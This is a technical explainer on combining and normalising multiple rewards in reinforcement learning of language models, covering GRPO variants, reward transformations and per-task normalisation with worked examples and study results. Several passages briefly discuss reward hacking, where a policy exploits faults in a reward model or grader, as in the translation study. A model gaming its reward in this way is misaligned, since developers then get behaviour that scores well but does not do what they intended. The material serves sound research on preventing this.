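Adaptive optimisers such as Adam do not correct this imbalance. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. This compensates when all the gradients are too large or too small, but not when they differ between tasks, because the estimate comes from the combined gradient. For parameters that all three tasks use, the estimate mostly reflects the writing prompts, so Adam divides the small code gradient by the same large number as the writing gradient.

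### How the dominant reward changes

A reward's spread depends on the policy as well as the grader, so the effective weights drift during training even if the developer changes no settings. The spread of a pass-or-fail reward falls from 0.5 at a success rate p of 0.5 to 0.3 at p = 0.9 and 0.1 at p = 0.99. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows, under a simplifying approximation, that the GRPO gradient from a group is also largest at p = 0.5.

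Suppose the trainer adds this correctness reward to a checklist reward with a constant spread of 0.15. At p = 0.5, correctness has more than three times the checklist's effective weight. At p = 0.99, the checklist has the larger weight on average, but the balance depends on the group. If one of a group's eight responses is wrong, correctness has a spread of 0.33 and still outweighs the checklist, but in the 92% of groups where none is wrong, the checklist alone determines the advantages.

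Average scores do not show which reward has the most influence. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, point out that a reward close to its upper limit can still have substantial influence if it varies within groups. For example, a format reward that seven of eight responses earn has a mean of 0.875 and a spread of 0.33, which is four times the spread of a checklist reward where half the responses miss one of six items.

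When every response fails, a small reward takes over, as the format reward did in the earlier group of eight wrong answers, and its coefficient stops mattering. The total is then a constant plus λs, where s is an auxiliary score and λ its coefficient. Group normalisation gives

A = λ(s − mean of s) / (λ × spread of s) = (s − mean of s) / (spread of s)

and λ cancels. Reducing the coefficient further has no effect until other small rewards, or the tiny constant that trainers add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, become comparable to it.

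Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Success earned 10 points, and at each step the agent also earned a reward for improving its prediction of the next observation, with a coefficient λ of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. The advantages were about equally large at all three settings, and the success rate always ended at 1% or below. Removing only the division by the spread restored performance to the baseline. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its trainer computed the spread over individual steps rather than whole attempts, which allows much larger advantages than a small group of complete responses would. The collapse may therefore be less severe in other setups, but dividing by the spread still cancels λ in them.

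Wang also found that the risk of an auxiliary reward taking over depends on how long it keeps varying. The prediction reward kept fluctuating as the agent moved between situations, so it stayed influential while the agent was failing. Developers can also use this effect deliberately. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity reward so that groups whose answers are all right or all wrong still produce a gradient, which in those groups comes from the diversity reward alone.

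### Suppression by scale and conflict between objectives

A reward can stagnate because its effective weight is too small, or because responses that score well on it score badly on another reward. Rescaling fixes only the first problem.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients that two standardised rewards would produce on their own. The combined gradient points along

w₁σ₁g₁ + w₂σ₂g₂

Rescaling a reward changes the length of its term but not the angle between g₁ and g₂. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, a moderate conflict. With equal effective weights, a small step raises each reward in proportion to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With effective weights of 1 and 5, the reward with the smaller weight changes in proportion to 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5, so it falls. Equalising the spreads would let both rewards improve again. But if the gradients point in exactly opposite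 directions, any choice of weights either improves one reward at the other's expense or cancels the update.

The four responses in the worked case show both problems. Dividing each reward by its own spread before adding gives totals of −0.46, +0.63, −0.27 and +0.09. Response 2, which is correct and moderately rated, now ranks first instead of third, so the difference in scale had been suppressing the correctness reward. But response 1, which is also correct, is still last, and response 4, which is incorrect, is still above average, because the two rewards have a correlation of −0.91. To reinforce both correct responses, the developer would have to multiply correctness by more than 8 before adding it to the raw reward-model score, which would mean choosing to prioritize correctness over that score.

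Ichihara and colleagues created such a conflict in an instruction-following experiment by combining a reward model that tends to favour long responses with a reward for staying close to a reference length. Training a Qwen model with GRPO on the sum of the two rewards raised its reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalising the rewards separately gave scores of 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting values. They consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but it doesn't rule out a policy that improves both, because a response of the right length can still be better written.

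Two rewards may also conflict only after both have improved. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn digital music files into short programs, rewarding it for reproducing the notes faithfully and for writing readable code. They normalised the two rewards separately, so unequal spreads cannot explain a trade-off between them. Reinforcement learning improved an 8-billion-parameter model on both measures, but in runs with different weights, a higher weight on readability made the programs more readable and less faithful. They settled on giving readability half the weight of faithfulness.

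Giving more weight to the reward that lags behind can do harm when gradients conflict. Wang and colleagues' method favours rewards that are further below their upper limits. They acknowledge that it does not protect objectives the model has already mastered, and that the combined update can push against one of them.

Some conflicts come from a faulty grader. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to produce readable Chinese translations, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training, because the readability score did not penalise the wrong language. Normalising the rewards separately reduced this to 5.6%, and the judge preferred the result to the original model's output 71.7% of the time. Using GRPO on the summed rewards with a large penalty for the wrong language reduced it to 1.2%, and the judge preferred that result 71.5% of the time. Correcting the grader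 therefore worked about as well as correcting the scale, and doing both raised the preference rate to 74.0%.

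## Mapping scores to a common range

A developer can pass each grader's scores through a fixed function before training on them, so that an answer check, a checklist and a reward model all return rewards in the same range, usually 0 to 1. Because the function does not depend on the current batch, a given response gets the same reward throughout training. The usual functions never reverse the order of two scores, but they differ in how much of the distance between scores they preserve.

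### Clipping

Clipping to the interval from a to b replaces a score r with

f(r) = min(max(r, a), b)

Scores inside the interval stay as they are. All scores above b become identical, and so do all scores below a.

Reward clipping became standard through Atari games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) and trained it on seven games with the same architecture and settings. Because scores differ greatly between games, the researchers set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. This limited the size of the error gradients and made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games, but they acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. A 2015 successor clipped rewards to [−1, 1]. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that rewards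 of 1 and 1,000 then look the same to the agent, even if they come from very different game states.

Researchers accepted this loss because scores vary so widely between games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) compared clipping with a method that keeps the original rewards and adapts to their scale during learning. The adaptive method did at least as well on 32 of 57 games. Its median advantage was only 0.4%, but large gains in a few games raised the mean advantage to 34%.

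Clipping also removes differences between reward model scores. For example, clipping −2, 1, 4 and 5 to [−1, 1] gives −1, 1, 1 and 1, so training can no longer favour the response that scored 5 over the one that scored 1.

### Linear rescaling

Linear rescaling with fixed bounds a and b computes

f(r) = (r − a) / (b − a)

Linear rescaling preserves the order of scores and the relative size of the gaps between them. It changes only the zero point and unit, which are partly arbitrary in a reward model. GRPO's normalisation cancels linear rescaling of a single reward, so rescaling matters only when the trainer adds several rewards, or mixes graders in a batch without dividing by the spread.

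Some graders have natural bounds. If a judge scores from 1 to 10, an 8 becomes (8 − 1)/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.78. A reward model has no natural bounds, so the developer has to estimate them from its scores on sample responses. The bounds also determine how much the reward counts when it is added to others. Widening them from [−10, 10] to [−100, 100] divides the difference between any two scaled scores by ten, which reduces the reward's influence on the sum by the same factor.

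*First return, then explore* (2020) used a related method on Atari, multiplying all the rewards in a game by one constant to bring different games to about the same scale. The researchers calculated each game's constant from demonstrations before the phase of training that used it. They did not want to clip rewards because, in games such as Pitfall and Skiing, the size of a reward indicates how important an action is.

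### The sigmoid

The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers usually apply it to the difference between a response's score s and the score s_ref of a reference response to the same prompt:

f(s) = σ(s − s_ref)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of the response's score minus the reference's score is the reward model's predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the response to the reference. The sigmoid keeps the order of scores but compresses gaps far from the reference. Its slope is 0.25 where the two scores are equal, 0.045 where the response scores 3 points higher, and 0.0025 where it scores 6 points higher.

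Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary offset that a reward model can add to all its scores for a prompt. This is essential when the mapping function is curved. In the earlier example, two poems scored 3.2 and 2.2 and two legal answers scored −4.0 and −5.0, and the predicted preference was the same in each pair. Without a reference, the sigmoid maps the poems' scores to 0.96 and 0.90, and the legal answers' scores to 0.018 and 0.007. The gap between the poems is then more than five times the gap between the legal answers, purely because of the offset.

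### The log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a different function by asking what training should aim for. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference, so its probability of being good is σ(s − s_ref). The ideal policy would then produce responses as the starting policy π₀ does, but conditional on their being good. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to

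π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)

Training on human preferences usually maximises a reward u minus a penalty for moving away from π₀. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the policy that does this best has probabilities proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^u

The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of the probability of being good:

u = log σ(s − s_ref)

This function is close to the straight line s − s_ref well below the reference and flattens towards 0 above it. It preserves the order of scores and most of the differences between poor responses, but removes most of the differences between good ones. It caps rewards at 0 but has no lower limit, so it does not give them a common range.

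Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. With raw scores as rewards, the ideal policy favours the second response by an extra factor of 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues consider the smaller factor more sensible, because people would hardly notice the difference between the responses and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

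The logarithm also gives addition a clear meaning. If judgements of different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that a response is good in every respect is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(all good) = log P(good₁) + … + log P(good_n)

For example, response A has a 0.9 probability of being helpful enough and a 0.9 probability of being harmless enough, while response B has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Each response's raw scores, measured from the references, add up to 4.39, so a raw sum treats the two as equal. The probability of being good on both counts is 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so the sum of log-sigmoids favours A, by a factor of 1.8 in probability. An excellent score on one property can no longer make up for a poor score on another.

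Wang and colleagues tested this with PPO on separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the sum of transformed scores with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. The transformed sum gave better results at every level of drift from the starting model, as scored by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. It also did better when they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one. That procedure allows little reward hacking, which suggests that the way of combining the scores helped apart from any effect on reward hacking.

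An ablation on the helpfulness task showed that the reference matters. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than using raw scores, and subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference. The reference also affects how much weight a property gets. If it is low, the policy's scores soon exceed it, the reward flattens, and training concentrates on the other properties. For helpfulness alone, the reference was the 85th percentile of scores from the starting model.

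The argument is harder to apply to a mixture of graders. An answer check that returns 0 would contribute log 0, which is minus infinity, so the developer has to assume an error rate for the check. At 1%, a pass contributes −0.01 and a failure −4.6, and a different rate would give the check a different weight. GRPO also divides the sum by a spread that varies from prompt to prompt, so the result no longer corresponds to a log probability.

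In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several transformations of a single reward model's scores. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data, then had another model compare its responses with the starting model's. The win rates are adjusted for response length, and 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
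|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Linear, between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, minus a reference | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid, minus a reference | 70.8% |

The clipping and linear methods here use bounds that move during training, so the results are limited evidence about fixed bounds. The clipping bounds rise with the average score, so they set no lasting ceiling, while the linear method keeps every reward between 0 and 1. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on raw scores also reduced reward hacking. The log-sigmoid performed weakly here, in contrast to Wang and colleagues' findings, but the two studies used different models, data and reference scores.

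Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid helped less with GRPO. They attribute this to GRPO having no value network, since value networks have difficulty learning from very large rewards. GRPO's rescaling may be another reason. Suppose four responses score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. The sigmoid reduces their standard deviation from 1.12 to 0.0025, but GRPO then divides by that standard deviation, giving advantages of −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91. If this is the only reward, the sigmoid changes how much each response contributes to the update but hardly reduces the update's size.

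### Thresholding

A threshold τ turns any score into a pass or a fail:

f(s) = 1 if s ≥ τ, otherwise 0

Thresholding a score preserves only which side of the threshold a response falls on. Two nearly identical responses can receive 0 and 1 if their scores fall just either side of it, while large differences between scores on the same side are lost. A threshold that is too high or too low for the current policy also produces many zero-variance groups, in which every response gets the same reward.

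Cheng and colleagues show that binary rewards can work across varied domains. In their logic tasks, a response earned the reward only if it matched every element of the reference answer, even in puzzles with a grid of 15 by 10 entries. To limit uninformative prompts, they filtered the data beforehand, removing prompts that a weak model solved in at least 15 of 16 attempts and those that a strong model never solved. Together with other filters and deduplication, this reduced the data from about 685,000 examples to 92,000.

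Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3% on 17 benchmarks, compared with 35.4% for the best of three models trained from the same base on mathematics or science data. At 32 billion parameters, the averages were 54.2% and 47.5%. In the smaller experiment with equal samples from each domain, training on the mixture matched or exceeded training on single domains. These results show that a common binary reward can work when every domain has answers or tests to check against, but not that it is better than partial credit, because no run used any other reward. Training with binary rewards did not prevent a large gain on one benchmark that awarded partial credit, a set of logic puzzles on which the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% and the three models it was compared with scored 1% or less.

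### Binary and soft scores from the same verifier

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared binary rewards with soft rewards. They took college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, removed the multiple-choice options and kept the correct option as a free-form reference answer. A verifier read the last line of each response and judged whether it matched the reference. The binary reward was the verdict, 0 or 1. The soft reward was the verifier's probability of a positive verdict relative to a negative one.

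One verifier was a general model with 72 billion parameters, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. Each verifier provided the rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with three algorithms: REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method; RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other responses in the group as a baseline; and GRPO. The table gives accuracy on 6,000 test questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.0% on them before this training.

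| Algorithm | Exact match, binary | 72B verifier, binary | 72B verifier, soft | 7B verifier, binary | 7B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 26.6% | 30.3% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 26.3% | 28.4% | 30.6% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| GRPO | 22.6% | 25.5% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 30.3% |

Soft rewards did better in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points. The 72-billion-parameter verifier also graded the test answers, so the advantage over exact matching may partly reflect what this grader accepts. This matters less when comparing binary and soft rewards from the same verifier.

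The advantage did not extend to school mathematics. With the 7-billion-parameter verifier, RLOO reached 63.0% with binary rewards and 62.9% with soft rewards, and GRPO reached 64.8% with binary rewards and 64.0% with soft rewards. Binary and soft rewards were nearly the same in mathematics because most soft rewards were close to 0 or 1. Of 3,000 soft rewards, 74% were below 0.1, 17% were at least 0.9, and only 9% lay in between.

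The preprint of the same title (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) somewhat weakens the case for soft rewards. Its comparison on exam questions includes a fourth algorithm, REINFORCE++, that is missing from the published version. With REINFORCE++, soft rewards lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 28.8% with the larger verifier and from 29.1% to 29.0% with the smaller one. The preprint also tested a soft version of the rule-based reward, the share of words common to the response and the reference. With RLOO, this reduced accuracy from 26.3% to 16.6%, so a finer scale helps only if its intermediate values measure something useful.

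Different verifiers can also spread their probabilities very differently between 0 and 1. When Su and colleagues took soft rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model without special training, accuracy fell to 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO. They suggest that such models are underconfident and give correct answers low probabilities, even when their yes-or-no verdicts may be right. With GRPO, accuracy was 27.1% using the same verifier, about the same as with the 72-billion-parameter one. GRPO divides by the group spread, which may have restored differences that the low probabilities had compressed, but the GRPO runs also sampled eight responses per prompt instead of four.

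### Equal ranges with unequal spreads

A common range limits how large a reward can be, but a reward's influence depends on how much it varies within a group. If an answer check and a judge both score from 0 to 1 and the trainer adds their scores, the score that varies more within a group has more influence.

| Response | Answer check | Judge | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | +0.90 |
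| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.85 | +1.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.90 |

The answer check's scores have a spread of 0.5, and the judge's have a spread of 0.05. The check moves each advantage up or down by about 1.0 and the judge by about 0.1, so the check has about ten times as much effect even though both have the same range and weight.

The choice of transformation can create such differences from identical scores. Here are the reward-model scores −2, 1, 4 and 5 after five transformations, with a reference score and threshold of 2 where needed:

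| Transformation | Resulting rewards | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to [−1, 1] | −1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear, bounds −10 and 10 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02, 0.27, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Log-sigmoid | −4.02, −1.31, −0.13, −0.05 | 1.61 |
| Threshold | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The linear, sigmoid and threshold rewards all lie between 0 and 1, but the threshold reward has more than three times the spread of the linear reward. Making every reward binary doesn't equalise the spreads either, because the spread of a binary reward depends on the task's pass rate.

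### When the policy outgrows the bounds

Developers choose bounds from the responses available before training, but training changes how the model responds. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that the scale and frequency of rewards in 57 Atari games changed significantly as agents learned. Reward-model scores also tend to rise, because training is meant to raise them.

Suppose a developer maps reward model scores from the range −5 to 5 onto 0 to 1 and clips anything outside the bounds. A later group of responses scores 4, 5, 6 and 7, which become 0.9, 1, 1 and 1. The trainer can still discourage the worst response but can't distinguish between the others. Once a group scores 6, 7, 8 and 9, every reward is 1 and the reward model has no influence. Any other rewards then determine the update alone. If they push scores back below 5, the reward model regains its influence.

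Without clipping, the scores of 6 to 9 become 1.1 to 1.4. This preserves the differences between them, but the rewards no longer share a range with those of other graders, and the policy can keep raising them by exploiting faults in the reward model. With a sigmoid, the reward model loses influence gradually as scores rise. For four responses that score 1.5 and 0.5 points below the reference and 0.5 and 1.5 points above it, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24. If all four scores rise by 6.5 points, it falls to 0.0025, and the reward model has almost no influence compared with an answer check whose standard deviation is 0.5.

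This loss of influence can be useful, because very high scores are often the least reliable. It is harmful if higher scores still reflect real improvements. The developer can move the bounds or choose a stronger reference response, but a given response then earns a different reward than before, and the reward's weight changes during training.

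## Normalising by group, batch or task statistics

Fixed bounds go out of date as the policy improves. A trainer can instead measure the rewards as training proceeds and rescale them to match. The advantage then has the form

A = (r − b) / s

where b is a baseline, usually a mean reward, and s is a divisor, usually a spread. The trainer can compute them from the responses to one prompt, from the whole batch, or from all recent responses to the same task. The baseline and the divisor need not come from the same set of responses.

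### Group statistics

GRPO takes both from the group. For G responses with mean μ and spread σ, the average squared advantage is

[(r₁ − μ)² + … + (r_G − μ)²] / (Gσ²) = σ² / σ² = 1

Every group whose rewards vary therefore has a mean squared advantage of 1, whatever its grader's scale. This includes the mathematics, code and writing groups, with spreads of 0.5, 0.1 and 2.74. Normalisation equalises these groups rather than whole tasks, so a task still loses influence if more of its groups have no variation in reward.

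Groups with the same mean square can still have very different advantages. With a binary reward and a share p of correct responses, the advantages are

correct: √((1 − p) / p)

wrong: −√(p / (1 − p))

When half the responses in a group are correct (p = 1/2), the normalised rewards are +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. At p = 1/8, the one correct response in a group of eight gets √7 ≈ +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtracting a mean and dividing by a spread never changes the shape of the distribution. One outlier among N otherwise tied rewards can reach √(N − 1), which is 2.65 for N = 8 and 15.97 for N = 256. The paper uses ranks instead to limit such outliers.

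Dividing by the group's standard deviation σ also changes how much each prompt counts. It multiplies the centred rewards by 1/σ, which is 2 for a prompt with pass rate p = 1/2 and 3.02 for one with p = 1/8. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions get extra weight. For large groups, the expected gradient from a prompt is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that this is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO maximises that quantity instead of the pass rate. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 10% to 20% increases 2 arcsin √p by 0.28, while raising the pass rate from 50% to 60% increases it by 0.20.

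Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. A developer who wants the highest average pass rate should value both improvements equally, but one who cares most about hard problems may welcome the extra weight. The effect is also limited in small groups. A group of eight with at least one correct and one wrong response has a standard deviation (σ) between 0.33 and 0.5, so no such group can get more than 1.51 times the weight of another. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured an average 1/σ of 2.84 on a set of hard prompts, 17% higher than the 2.43 on easy ones. Continuous rewards have no such lower limit on σ.

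### Centring without dividing

Liu and colleagues remove the difficulty weighting by leaving out the division. Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), uses

A = r − group mean

It also stops dividing each response's contribution by its length, a separate change that removes an incentive for long wrong answers. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that with binary rewards the expected gradient is then

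(G − 1)/G · ∇p

The factor (G − 1)/G appears because the group mean includes each response's own reward. This factor is the same for every prompt with the same group size, so the method maximises the average pass rate.

Leaving out the division does little harm to performance when all rewards come from the same kind of grader. In *BNPO*, Xiao, Zhang and Cao (2025) trained two models on mathematics with binary rewards. With centring alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 38.9% across benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.1% with either method. Wang and colleagues list two other methods that omit the division and rely on clipping, data filtering or momentum to keep training stable.

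In a mixed batch, centring alone brings the scale problem back, and the writing group again outweighs the code group by 27 to 1. Centring alone is safer if the grader keeps the spread of rewards within narrow limits. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) uses Dr. GRPO with a judge that compares every pair of responses in a group, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge ranks eight responses consistently, the rewards run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, with a spread of 0.33. If it decides each comparison at random, the spread is typically about 0.19, so centring alone gives random verdicts somewhat less weight than consistent ones.

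Xiao and colleagues' own method, Beta Normalization Policy Optimization (BNPO), treats the amount of division as something to adjust during training. For binary rewards it uses

A = (r − p) / f(p; α, β)

where f is the density of the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1:

f(p; α, β) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

The constant B(α, β) makes the area under the curve equal to 1. Setting α = β = 1 makes f equal to 1 everywhere, which leaves only the centring. Setting α = β = 3/2 makes f proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which gives GRPO's advantage up to a constant factor.

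At each step, BNPO estimates the mean m and variance v of the pass rates across the prompts in the batch and fits another Beta distribution to them. Its parameters are

a = m · (m(1 − m)/v − 1)

b = (1 − m) · (m(1 − m)/v − 1)

The method then sets α = 1 + a/3 and β = 1 + b/3. Xiao and colleagues prove that these values minimise the variance of the gradient estimate, assuming that the size of ∇ log π is unrelated to the size of the advantage.

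If the mean pass rate is 0.5 and its variance is 0.05, then a = b = 2 and α = β = 1.67. BNPO then gives a prompt with p = 1/8 a multiplier 1.74 times that of a prompt with p = 1/2, while under GRPO the ratio is 1.51. If the variance is 0.15, because the policy solves most prompts either nearly always or nearly never, then α = β = 1.11 and BNPO's ratio falls to 1.10, which is almost the same as centring alone.

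BNPO averaged 39.5% and 48.0% on the two models, about one percentage point above GRPO in each case. The experiments cover only mathematics, so they are weak evidence for using BNPO across several domains. Its divisor depends on pass rates, not on a reward's units, so it cannot put an unbounded reward model's scores on the same scale as an answer check. When one response has several binary rewards, Xiao and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each and average them.

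### Batch statistics

Batch normalisation pools the rewards of all the responses in a batch:

A = (r − batch mean) / batch spread

According to Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning practitioners commonly normalise advantages over a whole batch. With PPO, the value function has already subtracted a prediction for each prompt, which removes much of the difference between tasks. Pooling raw rewards skips that subtraction, so the difference remains. In the preprint of their study of exam questions, Su and colleagues normalised rewards over the batch for all their algorithms, and set the normalised rewards to zero if every reward in the batch was equal.

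An example batch has two tasks, a checklist task with a mean reward of 0.9 and a mathematics task with a mean reward of 0.2. The batch has a mean reward of 0.55 and a spread of 0.456.

| Response | Reward | Advantage, batch statistics | Advantage, group statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist 1 | 1 | +0.99 | +0.95 |
| Checklist 2 | 0.95 | +0.88 | +0.48 |
| Checklist 3 | 0.95 | +0.88 | +0.48 |
| Checklist 4 | 0.9 | +0.77 | 0 |
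| Checklist 5 | 0.7 | +0.33 | −1.91 |
| Mathematics 1 | 1 | +0.99 | +2.00 |
| Mathematics 2 to 5 | 0 | −1.21 each | −0.50 each |

The worst checklist response scores well above the shared mean, so the update reinforces it. Splitting the centred reward into two parts shows why:

r − batch mean = (r − task mean) + (task mean − batch mean)

The second part is +0.35 for every checklist response and −0.35 for every mathematics response. It accounts for 92% of the mean squared advantage on the checklist task, although it contains no information about which responses are better.

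This contamination mostly adds noise rather than pushing the policy consistently in a wrong direction. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels on average, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But a single update uses only a few samples, so it raises the probability of whichever checklist responses the policy happened to produce and lowers the probability of most of the mathematics responses. Limits on how far one update can move the policy also prevent exact cancellation. Reward models make the problem worse because their scores have an arbitrary zero, which can place an entire task above or below the batch mean.

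Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch spread avoids the contamination. It also removes the difficulty weighting, because every prompt gets the same divisor. But a common divisor doesn't change the ratios between tasks. The checklist rewards have a spread of 0.105 and the mathematics rewards 0.4, so after dividing both by 0.456, the mathematics advantages are still almost four times as large. Equalising the tasks requires a separate divisor for each.

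### PopArt and running statistics for each task

A batch may contain only a few prompts from a given task, so one batch gives an unreliable estimate of the spread of that task's rewards. The trainer can instead average the estimate over many batches. This approach goes back to PopArt ("preserving outputs precisely, while adaptively rescaling targets"), which *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* compared with reward clipping on Atari.

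PopArt normalises the targets that a value network learns to predict, such as the total future reward in a game. For each new target Y, it updates running averages of Y and Y²:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

The step size β determines how quickly older targets lose influence. The network produces a normalised prediction n(x), and the actual prediction is

v(x) = σ · n(x) + μ

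A change in μ or σ would alter v(x) for every input, even where the old predictions were correct. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time. If n(x) = w · h(x) + b, where h(x) is the output of the layer before, and the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, the new weights are

w′ = (σ / σ′) w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′

Suppose μ = 10, σ = 2 and n(x) = 0.5, so the prediction is 11. If the statistics change to μ′ = 12 and σ′ = 4, an unadjusted network would predict 14. With the new weights, n(x) becomes (2 × 0.5 + 10 − 12) / 4 = −0.25, and the prediction is still 4 × (−0.25) + 12 = 11.

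Running statistics also limit the effect of a sudden extreme value. If the trainer updates them with each new target before normalising it, the result cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in magnitude, or about 100 for β = 0.0001, however large the raw target is.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, extended the method to a single policy that plays many games. Each game i has its own running mean, spread and value output. With R for the total future reward, the advantage is

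A = (R − μ_i) / σ_i − n_i(x) = (R − v_i(x)) / σ_i

This is the ordinary advantage divided by the game's running spread. The policy does not receive the game's identity as an input, so it can play without a game label.

The spreads differed greatly across games and changed during training. In some games the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude as the agent improved. The table gives the median score over 57 Atari games as a percentage of human performance. The baseline is IMPALA, a distributed training system.

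| Rewards | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

Normalisation improved results even when rewards were clipped, so clipping them to a common range had not equalised the games. Rewards arrive at different rates, so their totals can differ greatly even when each one is at most 1. Hessel and colleagues also tested the separate value outputs without normalisation, to check whether those outputs explained the gain. That version performed slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain came from the rescaling.

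### EMA-GRPO

GRPO has no value network and therefore no predictions to preserve, but it can still use a running spread for each task. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OneThinker*, do this in EMA-GRPO, where EMA stands for exponential moving average. For each task they track

m₁ ← 0.99 m₁ + 0.01 × (mean reward in the batch)

m₂ ← 0.99 m₂ + 0.01 × (mean squared reward in the batch)

σ_task = √(m₂ − m₁²)

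and compute the advantage as

A = (r − group mean) / σ_task

(The paper omits the square in the second average, which gives the correct spread only for rewards of 0 or 1.) Subtracting the group mean removes differences in average reward between prompts. Each task has its own running spread, which is the divisor for all its prompts.

Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on images and videos with this method. Its graders included answer checks, a reward model and measures of overlap between predicted and true regions. The accuracy reward could reach 1 for a question, 2 for locating an object in both space and time, and 3 for outlining an object in an image. They compared the method with GRPO and Dr. GRPO after the same supervised fine-tuning:

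| Task | Fine-tuning only | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Locating events in time | 31.8 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Locating objects in images | 87.8 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Locating objects in space and time | 27.1 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking | 48.1 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Segmentation | 62.8 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

EMA-GRPO did best on all six tasks, averaging 64.0 against 60.5 for GRPO and 60.9 for Dr. GRPO. This is the most direct evidence for per-task normalisation, although the comparison gives one score per method without showing how much scores vary between repeated runs.

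The results support the proposed explanation less clearly. Feng and colleagues argue that without division, tasks with sparse rewards, such as mathematics, dominate those with dense rewards in a small range, such as object detection. If so, Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, should have favoured question answering at the expense of the visual tasks. But it scored only 0.4 points above GRPO on question answering, and did better than GRPO on tracking and on locating objects in images.

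EMA-GRPO equalises tasks only approximately, because σ_task includes differences between prompts as well as differences within groups:

σ_task² = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

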